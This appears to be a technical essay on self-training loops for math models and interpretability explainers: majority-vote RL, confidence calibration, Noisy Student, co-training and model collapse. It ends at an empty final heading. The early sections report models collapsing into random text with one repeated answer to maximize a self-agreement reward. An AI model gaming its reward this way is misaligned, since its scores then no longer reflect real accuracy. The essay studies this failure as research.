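Since 2025, researchers have trained language models on math problems by majority vote, without using the correct answers. The model writes, say, 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Reinforcement learning then rewards each solution that reached that answer. This is much like training an explainer on its own most frequent labels, and researchers can see what goes wrong because the correct answers are known.

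*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with training on true answers, using a 7-billion-parameter math model. On two of three problem sets, the method did about as well. On the third and hardest, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy on separate test problems at first rose about as fast as with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving the model.

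At the collapse, the reward the model gave itself suddenly jumped. Shafayat and colleagues found that the outputs were essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This perfectly solves the task as the reward defines it, because all 32 solutions agree if the model always gives the same answer. An explainer that wrote "text" for every feature would score equally well on agreement.

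He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), found the same rise and fall with five kinds of reward based on a model's own confidence or agreement. Even their most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also proved that if the majority answer to a problem stays the same and each update makes it more probable, its probability converges to 1. An update that fully optimized the reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model, would change the majority answer's probability $p$ to

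$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether it is right or wrong. Real updates make only part of this change. When He, Zuo and colleagues trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence-based reward, the model kept its initial answer on 22 of them and became more certain of it. It went from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

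#### Rising averages and falling answers

Long before a collapse, average accuracy can rise while accuracy on many individual problems falls. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through majority-vote training. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy on a set of 500 problems rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, but its accuracy fell on 53.8% of the problems, and it learned to solve only 0.2% that it couldn't solve before. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, since any lasting drop counts as a loss but only a change from unsolved to solved counts as learning. For a newer model, Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell on just 0.8% of the problems, mostly because it could already solve most of them.

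On the Llama problems that ended up wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at the start of training, but almost never by the last third. In the majority-of-five example, a cluster always improves if the right label starts ahead, so something the example leaves out turned these answers wrong, most likely training on other problems.

Lin and colleagues propose using the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, as a warning sign. Measuring it doesn't require the true answers. The correct answer appeared in 41% of the Llama model's samples while the flip rate was high, and in 3% once it had fallen. Lin and colleagues used the flip rate to reduce the reward while answers were unstable, to give a small reward to any answer with at least a quarter of the votes, and to skip some updates on problems where one answer dominated.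 The Llama model's average accuracy across four problem sets rose from 24.1% with plain majority voting to 29.2%.

A builder could track the same number for feature labels. A falling flip rate means the labels are settling, whether they are right or wrong. The quarter-of-the-votes rule would also come too late for the earlier "shall" example, where only one of eight candidates was right.

#### When wrong votes cancel out

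The strongest evidence for majority voting comes from Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They argue that analyzing one problem at a time is misleading, because each training step applies the summed updates from many problems to a single model. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still pushed the model toward the correct answer on 82% of them.

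Whether wrong votes do harm then depends on whether they push in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues show that as the batch grows, the part of the update that points the wrong way, relative to the size of the correct update, approaches

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of problems with wrong labels, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and the correct updates, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how well the errors and the correct updates each line up across problems. If the errors don't line up at all, $\rho_e$ is zero and they cancel, however many there are.

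They tested this by corrupting true rewards in two ways and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at 1. The cosine fell to 0.29 when they flipped the same share by a rule that penalized the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. Flipping 31% by this rule made the cosine slightly negative. The errors in actual majority votes behaved like the random flips on all five models tested.

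Of 66 difficult test problems where the majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 steps of majority-vote training, about three times as many as chance would produce. Few changed from correct to wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues saw something similar on a very small scale. They trained a model on six problems where the training mostly rewarded wrong answers, and its answers to two unrelated problems changed from wrong to correct.

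These results limit what the majority-of-five example can prove. If what the explainer learns from the 80 good clusters carries over to the 20 bad ones, some of the bad ones will recover. But the results also suggest that recovery is least likely when the updates from wrong labels line up with each other. A math model's wrong answers, such as 14 in place of 12, are mostly peculiar to one problem. The "legal text" error is the same mistake across a whole family of features, so its updates probably do line up. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions and on problems that the model trains on repeatedly. They could measure $\rho_e$ because they had the true answers. Doing the same for an explainer would take a few hundred features with known labels.

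Their training runs were also short, and the model's outputs were already becoming more erratic after step 15, so the runs don't rule out the late collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. Training on true answers was already ahead by step 20, having raised the accuracy of the majority vote on test problems from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority-vote training.

#### Ways to delay the collapse

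Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. Stopping training early worked well, and true answers for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to choose when to stop. Training only on the easiest third of the problems, ranked by either the base model's accuracy or the size of its majorities, delayed the collapse considerably. Taking all the votes from the original model and keeping them fixed made training stable, with about the same accuracy.

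Fixed labels keep errors from compounding, but they also limit the gains. In the majority-of-five example, an explainer that kept training on the first round's winners would stay at 68% wrong labels in the bad clusters and 61% accuracy overall. Wilson and colleagues also found that a single update based on the original model's votes contained much less of the correct update than one based on current votes. The two results are compatible if fixed labels make training slower and more stable.

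Early stopping is less useful against entrenchment than against collapse, because entrenchment may never lower average accuracy. A builder would need to measure accuracy separately for each family of similar features, with enough known labels in each family to notice a drop.

Another approach is to take votes on differently worded versions of the same question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the votes' accuracy stayed stable with this change on three Qwen models, but dropped sharply under plain majority voting. Rewording an explainer's prompt is easy, but the feature's vector stays the same, so an error that comes from the vector will probably remain.

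The training reward gives little warning of false labels. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with false answers to a set share of the problems, up to 90%. For a Llama model trained on math, the reward rose along nearly the same curve whatever the share, but performance on new problems suffered once at least half the answers were false.

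### Whether an explainer's confidence is good enough for selection

Votes are harder to count for explanations than for math. Two solutions that end in 12 agree, but "legal text" and "clauses in contracts" might not be the same label. Someone has to set a rule for when labels match, or have another language model judge. If the rule is loose, several vague labels can be counted as one and get more votes than a specific label.

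The best evidence on explainers' confidence concerns activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five measures of confidence on four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters, using 6,000 samples for each oracle. The target models had each learned a secret word from a set of 20 and never wrote it. The oracle had to name the word from the target model's activations, so every answer was either right or wrong.

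Selecting labels requires a measure that ranks right answers above wrong ones. The table gives the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. It also gives the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The ranges cover the four oracles.

| Measure of confidence | Right answer ranks higher | Calibration error |
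|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 40–53% | 56–78 points |
| Probability of the label "very high" among five fixed labels | 64–81% | 7–43 points |
| Probability of the answer's words | 67–91% | 4–26 points |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 72–89% | 6–18 points |
| Forced choice among the 20 possible words | 92–96% | 8–13 points |

An explainer's stated confidence would therefore be a poor way to select labels. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Agreement is a much better criterion and needs no list of possible answers. Filtering by agreement would probably raise the share of right labels in a first round of self-training, since the oracles' free answers were right only 22% to 43% of the time.

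The remaining errors are systematic, however. When an oracle answered freely and was wrong, it wrote something generic such as "secret" or "password", often copied from the question, or nothing at all. It almost never named a different word from the list. The same generic answers recurred across different secret words. Agreement usually ranked them below the right answers, but a few will pass any threshold and, once in the training set, reinforce one another.

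A threshold would also skew the training set toward easy cases. Torrielli and colleagues found that accuracy varied about tenfold between secret words. Most of the confident answers would come from words that oracles already recognized, with few or none from the difficult ones.

A method that selects from an explainer's free answers can't select a right answer the explainer never gives. In 44% to 64% of cases, none of the oracle's 20 sampled answers contained the secret word. Forced choice, in which the oracle assigns a probability to every word on the list, still found the word in about a quarter of those cases, compared with a twentieth for guessing. So in 10% to 18% of all cases, the oracle could pick out the right word but never produced it in 20 attempts. An explainer that writes "legal text" eight times out of eight may likewise be able to pick out a right label that it never writes.

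A builder could try something similar with features by having the explainer score a short list of candidate labels, including those of neighboring features and plain descriptions such as "the word 'shall'". But features don't come with a complete list of possible labels, and a forced choice always picks one, even if the right label is missing. The probabilities still come from the explainer, so an error it learned from its seed labels will affect them.

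None of the four oracles had trained on its own selected answers. A loop that rewards agreement will raise it for right and wrong labels alike, as in the majority-of-five example. A threshold that works in the first round may accept nearly every label by the third, so the builder has to measure calibration again each round against features with known labels. A few known cases can be enough, since Torrielli and colleagues needed only five known words to tune the agreement measure. But the known cases have to resemble the others. On one oracle, they fitted four corrections to agreement scores from ten words and tested them on the other ten. One correction cut the calibration error from 6 points to 3, and the other three raised it to 9.

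## Adding noise and independent students between rounds

Filtering by confidence or agreement leaves an explainer's most confident mistakes in the next training set. A builder can also change how the next explainer learns from that set, to make the mistakes harder to copy. Researchers who train image classifiers do this either by distorting the student model's inputs during training or by training two students and having each label data for the other.

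### Noisy Student training

The best-known method of the first kind comes from Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*. ImageNet is a collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes. The method has four steps:

1. Train a teacher on the labeled photographs.
2. Have the teacher label a much larger set of unlabeled photographs. The teacher sees them undistorted.
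3. Train a new student, at least as large as the teacher, on both sets together. The student sees rotated, sheared and recolored copies. During training, random units of its network switch off (dropout) and random layers drop out entirely (stochastic depth).
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat from step 2.

The unlabeled set started at about 300 million photographs. Xie and colleagues kept only those that a small classifier could label with at least 30% confidence and evened out the classes, which left 81 million different photographs.

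The teacher might label a clear photograph "dragonfly", and the student is then trained to give the same label to a tilted, darkened copy. Without this difference between their inputs, a student identical to its teacher would already match the teacher's soft labels and have nothing to learn.

The final network reached 88.4% accuracy, a record at the time, compared with 85.5% for the same network trained on the labeled photographs alone. Accuracy after the three rounds was 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4%, so most of the gain came in the first. The third round also doubled the ratio of pseudo-labeled to labeled photographs in each batch, so repetition may not explain that round's gain.

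The network improved much more on difficult photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 83.7%. On ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as blur and fog, it rose from 62.6% to 76.5% at the standard resolution.

Xie and colleagues tested the noise's effect by removing it for the unlabeled photographs only, in a single round with a smaller network.

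| Training | 1.3 million unlabeled | 130 million unlabeled |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled photographs only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Noisy student | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| No distortion of the photographs | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| No distortion, dropout or stochastic depth | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Noise in the teacher as well | 83.7% | 84.4% |

Removing the noise eliminated the entire gain with the smaller set and about three quarters of it with the larger set. Xie and colleagues attribute the rest to the randomness of training itself.

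The evidence that students should be large is less clear. A teacher with 77.3% accuracy produced a student of its own size with 77.9% and a larger one with 79.5%, but the larger network reaches 79.2% when trained on the labeled photographs alone. When the 88.4% network taught smaller students, they all beat their own baselines, but the best reached only 86.9%.

This is compatible with the success of Pepper and colleagues' tiny adapters, which were too small to memorize individual labels. A large student could memorize the labels, but noise makes copying them harder. The adapters could also use everything the unchanged language model had already learned.

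Dropping the labeled photographs reduced accuracy the most. A small student trained only on pseudo-labels reached 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a network trained only on true labels. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two photograph collections. Training on both sets together gave 77.9%.

Later methods often kept the noise but no longer trained in separate rounds. In FixMatch (2020), a single network labels a lightly distorted photograph and learns to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy.

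### When noise can overturn a wrong label

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) explains how such a student can outperform its teacher. In the paper, two examples are neighbors if small changes, such as the distortions used in training, can make them nearly identical. A student trained with those changes tends to give neighbors the same label.

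Suppose a teacher mistakes some dogs for wolves, mostly dogs photographed in snow. In the graph below, each letter is a photograph of a dog, lines join neighbors, and a star marks each photograph the teacher labeled "wolf".

```
A --- B --- C* --- D --- E --- F          G* --- H* --- I*
```

A student that must label neighbors alike gives each chain a single label, the one that disagrees least with the teacher's labels.

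| Chain | Disagreements if "dog" | Disagreements if "wolf" | Student's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to F | 1 | 5 | dog |
| G to I | 3 | 0 | wolf |
| All nine, if F and G were neighbors | 4 | 5 | dog |

The student corrects C but keeps the mistakes on G, H and I, because none of those three has a correctly labeled neighbor and the student can fit the teacher's labels for them perfectly.

Cropping out the snow might make G a neighbor of F, and then all three would change to "dog". Rotating G wouldn't help, since the snow would still be there. Noise helps only if it changes whatever the mistake depends on. Too much noise can also add mistakes. If a distortion made G a neighbor of ten correctly labeled wolves, the count would be 14 to 5 for "wolf", and the student would mislabel all nine dogs.

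A single link is enough here only because this student can never separate neighbors. A real student can, at some cost, so the theorem requires many links. It assumes that the teacher is wrong on less than a third of every class. It also assumes that any group of examples from one class, up to the size of the teacher's mistakes, has a neighborhood at least $c$ times as large as the group, with $c$ above 3. This is the expansion assumption. (This $c$ is on a different scale from the one in Lang and colleagues' bound.) The student that best balances agreement with the teacher against consistency between neighbors then satisfies

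$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{teacher's error} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the share of examples that a small change could carry across the boundary into another class. If $c$ is 5, the student makes at most half the teacher's errors, plus $2.5\mu$. As $c$ falls to 3, the guaranteed improvement disappears. However dense the links are, the theorem also caps $c$ at one over the teacher's worst error rate in any class. A teacher that is wrong on a quarter of some class therefore gives a $c$ of at most 4.

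Wei and colleagues looked for correctly classified neighbors of misclassified pictures with an image generator, which let them search every picture it could produce. They show typical misclassified pictures beside the neighbors they found. The nearest pictures in a sample of 100,000 generated ones were much farther away. Misclassified pictures may therefore be linked to correctly classified ones through pictures that are not in the training set. The student benefits from these links because what it learns on one picture carries over to similar ones.

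Under the theorem, an example is consistent only if no allowed change alters the student's answer. Lang and colleagues later relaxed this to require only that the student give most examples the same label as most of their neighbors, which is closer to how trained networks behave.

### Two students that label for each other

Co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in 1998, trains two students on different sources of information about each example, called views. To classify web pages by topic, one student might use the words on a page and the other only the links pointing to it. Each student labels pages for the other to learn from. The original theory assumes that either view alone is enough to determine the topic and that, among pages on the same topic, the two views are independent.

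Suppose the student that uses words labels every page containing "jaguar" as a page about animals, which is a systematic error for that student. The student that uses only links then gets many pages linked from car sites with the label "cars" and a few with the label "animals". Its input doesn't include the word "jaguar", so for this student the errors are scattered, and it can average them out.

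This works only if the two students make different mistakes. Suppose both label the same 1,000 features, each gets 200 wrong, and each feature has only one possible wrong label. The builder keeps the labels on which the students agree.

| Features both get wrong | Labels they agree on | Wrong among those | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (independent errors) | 680 | 6% | 320 |
| 150 | 900 | 17% | 100 |
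| 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 0 |

Filtering for agreement between two explainers removes most mistakes if their errors are independent, but none if their errors are identical. Explainers with identical errors agree on everything, so a builder who sees almost no disagreement learns very little about accuracy.

Photographs don't come with two natural views, so Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *CLS*, used two networks of the same design with different random starting weights. Each network learns from its own labels and from the other's, a method they call cross-labeling. Both get their labels from lightly distorted photographs and train on heavily distorted ones, as in FixMatch. Each label has a weight

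$$w = 1 - \frac{H}{\log C}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $H$ is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over the classes. With two classes, a 99% prediction has a weight of about 0.92 and a 55% prediction about 0.01. The networks exchange only labels above a chosen weight. Yao and colleagues warn that if the networks exchanged everything, they could become copies of each other and lose the differences that made the exchange useful.

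CLS beat earlier methods by large margins on two standard photo datasets. But it also taught the networks which class each photo was least likely to belong to, so the overall result doesn't show how much the exchange contributed. The weight threshold doesn't protect against a mistake that both networks make confidently.

### Applying noise to explainers

None of the explainers described so far trained with the full Noisy Student method or exchanged labels with a second explainer, but several projects have tested parts of these methods.

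#### Different texts for the same feature

Different sets of activating passages are the closest equivalent to distorted photographs. Their advantage over distortions is that two sets for the same feature always need the same label, so linking them can't connect features that need different labels.

Suppose a labeling model receives six sets of passages for a feature that activates on the word "shall". If all six come from the strongest activations, they all contain legal prose, and the model writes "legal text" six times. If the sets cover the whole range of activation strengths, two of them might contain enough lines like "Shall we dance?" to produce the right label. Choosing the most common label would still give "legal text", by four to two. Giving the model all the passages at once would probably work better than a vote, because "the word 'shall'" fits every passage and "legal text"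 doesn't.

This kind of noise affects only models that read passages. An explainer that reads the feature's vector gets the same input whichever passages the builder picks. An explainer of activations can receive more varied input, and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested two ways of providing it. One version received activations from 28 layers at once instead of one, and was better at naming concepts that the researchers had injected at an early layer. Another version was trained on activations averaged over 4 to 256 positions for a quarter of its examples. On ordinary single-position activations, it did about as well as before on most tests and was better at revealing secret words, though the researchers couldn't explain why.

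These results show that varied input can help, but they don't test Noisy Student's central idea. The first version simply had more information, and in the second, the activation to be rebuilt changed along with the input. A test would be to have the explainer describe one view of an activation, then train it to give the same description from another view.

#### Varied injection strength

Pepper and colleagues varied the strength of the vector in the prompt, but only after training. At three different strengths, the untrained method described one feature active on event-handling code as a small hill, an alarm and a formal meeting. The trained adapter described it as event handlers at all three.

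Varying the vector's strength during training is still only a proposal, and it looks weak. It leaves the vector's direction unchanged, so it can't link "shall" to anything outside the legal-sounding region. At very low strengths the adapter gives a typical label from its training set, and training for consistency there might teach it to write generic labels everywhere. Changing the direction slightly would create more links, but some would join "shall" to "hereby", which needs a different label.

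#### A fresh student each round

Xie and colleagues tested whether a student should start from its teacher's weights. When the teacher's accuracy was 86.4%, a student that started from those weights did not improve on it, while one trained from scratch reached 86.9%. On a much smaller network, the difference was 0.1 percentage points.

He and colleagues started their second round from the first-round explainer, with a training objective that discouraged the new explainer from moving far from that model. Scores still rose in the second round, but there was no fresh explainer for comparison. With Pepper and colleagues' adapters, the comparison would take little compute, since training one for a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 10 GPU-hours.

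Training a new explainer from scratch discards only the mistakes stored in the old explainer's weights. If the "legal text" mistake is still in the new training set, the new explainer will learn it too.

### Finding a second explainer with different mistakes

A feature's activating passages and its vector already give two natural views of it. Models that read the passages tend to fail for different reasons than models that read the vector. A model that reads passages can be misled by an unrepresentative sample of them, while the untrained method for reading vectors favors meaning over spelling.

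Current projects pass labels between these two views in only one direction, from the passage reader to the vector reader. In a preliminary experiment, *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a vector reader on about 45,000 labels that had passed a quality test. The vector reader became much better at describing features but did not surpass the GPT-5 mini baseline. Co-training would also send labels back to the passage reader, but by then the vector reader has already learned the passage reader's systematic errors, so it can't correct them.

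One of Pepper and colleagues' adapters avoids this problem. It learned from activations for encyclopedia topics, where the topic is known in advance, and never saw a feature label. On two sets of features, text written from its labels activated the intended feature 39% and 47% of the time, compared with 37% and 51% for the standard labels. Its labels were much worse for picking out activating passages, with an F1 score of 0.52 on the first set, compared with 0.72 for the standard labels. Still, the adapter is accurate enough to be a plausible second student.

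Even this adapter might not help with "shall". It learned to name topics, so it could well output "law" and support the passage reader's mistake, even though the two explainers were trained on entirely separate data.

#### Explainers from different model families

A second explainer could also come from a different model family, such as Gemma instead of Llama. It would probably be less accurate, since Li and colleagues found that models generally explain their own features best, but that might be acceptable if its mistakes differed from the first explainer's. The target's vectors may also be the wrong size for the other model. He and colleagues avoided this problem by building each explainer from the target's own family, and they did not test other combinations.

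The nearest experiment is in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), which tested whether a natural language autoencoder's explanations help to pick out a true account of a conversation from false ones that differ in one or two claims. For the Qwen model, the explanations were read by reconstruction models, and one from another autoencoder family did no worse than the one trained with the explainer. For Gemma, the one trained with the explainer did better when the true account appeared in its original wording, which suggests that the pair had developed some habits of their own. But neither model's explanations separated true accounts from false ones well, and a reconstruction model from another family can't recover a detail that the explanation leaves out.

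#### What a common origin does to mistakes

Two explainers trained on the same seed labels will learn the same rules from them. Splitting the features between the explainers doesn't prevent this if one model wrote all the labels, because the "legal text" mistake will appear in both halves.

Shared pretraining has a similar effect. Yao and colleagues' networks began with different random weights, but two explainers built from the same language model begin with nearly identical ones. A different random seed mostly changes the order of the training examples and which outputs the explainer samples. If the language model strongly associates "shall" with law, both explainers start with that association.

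*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* gives some evidence that new seeds aren't enough. The researchers trained four versions of the method with three seeds each. Averaged over all 12 runs, performance on two tests peaked early and then declined, even as the training reward kept improving. Random differences between runs would tend to cancel in the average, so the decline probably has a common cause.

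Natural language autoencoders already train two models together, but the two are not very independent of each other. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the explainer and the reconstruction model both start as copies of the target model and first learn from summaries written by Claude.

Before letting two explainers label for each other, a builder can measure how independent their errors are. If each is wrong on 20% of 200 features with known labels and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about eight of the same features. If both are wrong on 30, keeping only the labels they agree on will leave most of their mistakes in the training set.

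## Keeping original labels in the training set

After each round of self-training, the builder can train the next explainer on the new labels alone or on the new and original labels together. Researchers have studied the same choice for models that generate text and images. These models can degrade when trained repeatedly on their own output, a problem called model collapse. Keeping the original data limits the damage, but this protects an explainer only to the extent that its original labels are correct.

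### Refitting a bell curve to its own samples

The simplest model that can collapse is a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), which has only a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. In each round, we draw $n$ numbers from the current curve and fit a new curve to them, using their average $\bar{x}$ as its mean and their average squared distance from $\bar{x}$ as its variance. The next round starts from the new curve.

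The fitted variance tends to be too small, because $\bar{x}$ comes from the same numbers and so lies closer to them than $\mu$ does:

$$\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 = \sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 - n(\bar{x}-\mu)^2$$

On average, the first term on the right is $n\sigma^2$ and the second is $\sigma^2$. Dividing the difference by $n$ gives an expected variance of

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

Each round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor.

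| Rounds | Variance left, 10 samples per round | Variance left, 100 samples per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |

Meanwhile, the mean drifts randomly. Its expected squared distance from the original mean equals the variance lost so far, so the chain ends with a very narrow curve centered on a random point.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance still shrinks in most runs. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, and the product of many such factors is usually below 1 (a 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves 75%). With ten samples per round, a typical run has about a tenth of its variance left after 20 rounds, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average up. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*,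 found that the spread of a Gaussian vanishes in roughly $n$ rounds.

### Language models trained on their own text

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the corrected version of the bell curve also eventually loses all its variance. They then looked for similar behavior in OPT-125m, a small language model. They fine-tuned it on a set of Wikipedia articles, then had it write the next 64 tokens after every 64-token block in those articles. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next model, and so on for nine generations.

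The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles, where a lower number means better predictions. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later training sets contained no original text, but only slightly when every training set included a random 10% of the original text. The runs with original text also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

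The later models increasingly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also wrote some text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

Sampling alone can remove rare cases. If one text in 1,000 has some property, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing none with it. A model that learns only from a sample without the property cannot recover it. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original data.

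This loss was probably larger in the OPT experiment than it would be in a loop that samples its output at random. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so avoids rare wording even before any retraining.

### Adding new data instead of replacing the old

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that most earlier experiments discarded the old data after each round. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After each round, they had the latest model write a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment, they replaced the previous data with the new stories. In the other, they added the new stories to the originals and all those generated since. They then trained a new model from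 scratch on the resulting data.

The error on original stories rose with every round when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the old ones. Models trained on a purely synthetic set of the same growing size still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger training set doesn't fully explain the difference.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression. If $E$ is the first model's expected squared error, the error after $t$ rounds is

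$$E\,t \ \text{ with replacement,} \qquad E\left(1+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{9}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{t^2}\right) \ \text{ with accumulation.}$$

The second sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the original if new labels replace the old ones and 1.63 times if they accumulate. The labels from round $i$ make up $1/i$ of the training set when they enter it, so their noise shifts the model $1/i$ as much as it would under replacement and adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error.

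This proof assumes that each round's noise is independent and averages zero, as scattered errors would. A systematic error behaves differently in the same equations. Suppose the original labels are correct on average, but every new model adds the same slant $b$ to the labels it writes. The shifts then all point the same way, and the total slant after $t$ rounds is

$$b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{t}\right)$$

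This sum has no upper limit. The slant reaches $1.9b$ after 10 rounds and $4.2b$ after 100, compared with $9b$ and $99b$ if new labels replaced the old ones. Accumulating labels greatly slows the growth of a systematic error that the loop itself produces, but doesn't stop it.

Rare details can also disappear while the error stays under control. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces. With accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The error also rose slowly, unlike in the language models.

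### When part of the data follows a wrong rule

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about mixed data. In their regression problem, some labels follow the true rule plus noise, and a share $p$ follow a different rule. With $n$ examples, $d$ inputs per example and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the test error for large $n$ is about

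$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

where $c^2$ measures how far apart the two rules are. The fitted model is a weighted average of the two rules, so it misses the true one by a fraction $p$ of the difference. More data reduces the first term and leaves the second alone.

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $d = 100$, $c^2 = 1$ and 10% wrong-rule labels, each term is 0.01 at 10,000 examples. At a million, the first term has fallen to 0.0001, but the second is still 0.01, so the total is just above 0.01. Dohmatob and colleagues warn that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. In this example, 1% wrong-rule labels do eventually stop the improvement, but the limit is 0.0001, which hardly matters until the builder has about a million examples.

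Giving the synthetic labels less weight doesn't solve the problem, since the best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows. The performance of small networks trained on handwritten digits leveled off, as the theory predicts. In GPT-2 models trained on children's stories, synthetic data slowed improvement. The researchers expect a plateau but did not observe one.

Both theorems can be true because they describe different errors. Gerstgrasser and colleagues add fresh random noise in each round, while Dohmatob and colleagues mix in labels from a rule that stays wrong. Systematic errors in seed labels are closer to the second case.

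### What each side means by collapse

The two groups also use the word "collapse" differently.

| Work | What counts as collapse | Effect of keeping original data |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Rare cases disappear, and later the output bears little resemblance to the original data | Only minor degradation when 10% of the original text stays |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Error grows without limit over the rounds | Prevents collapse if all data accumulate |
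| Dohmatob and colleagues | More training data stops reducing the error | Doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse. In one case, two groups looked at the same plot of an image generator's error, which doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

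Schaeffer and colleagues predict that synthetic data won't make large language models fail catastrophically, because developers keep their old data. They expect models to lose some rare cases, but can't say how many or how quickly. They acknowledge that the theory linking accumulation to bounded error hasn't been extended to the loss of rare cases, which is the question that matters most for feature labels. Two of the four researchers also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so this is partly one side's account of the dispute.

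Later work narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle on a definition. *Context Collapse* (2026) still counts at least eight definitions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that accumulating real data mitigates it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data, even though its error is bounded.

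The kind of synthetic data matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that after a single round, most of the benefits came from synthetic text that rephrased existing documents. Newly written textbook-style material often made models worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. A feature label is more like the textbook-style material, since the explainer has no existing description to rephrase.

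Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* that variance is the wrong thing to watch, because it usually shrinks too slowly to matter in practice. They repeatedly trained image generators on the generators' own output, replacing the data each time. The overall range of the images stayed fairly stable, but the images bunched into many tight clusters, and later models mostly copied their training images. A set of labels could likewise still cover law, cooking and geography while the labels for each subject shrink to a few stock phrases.

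### How a loop can amplify a bias

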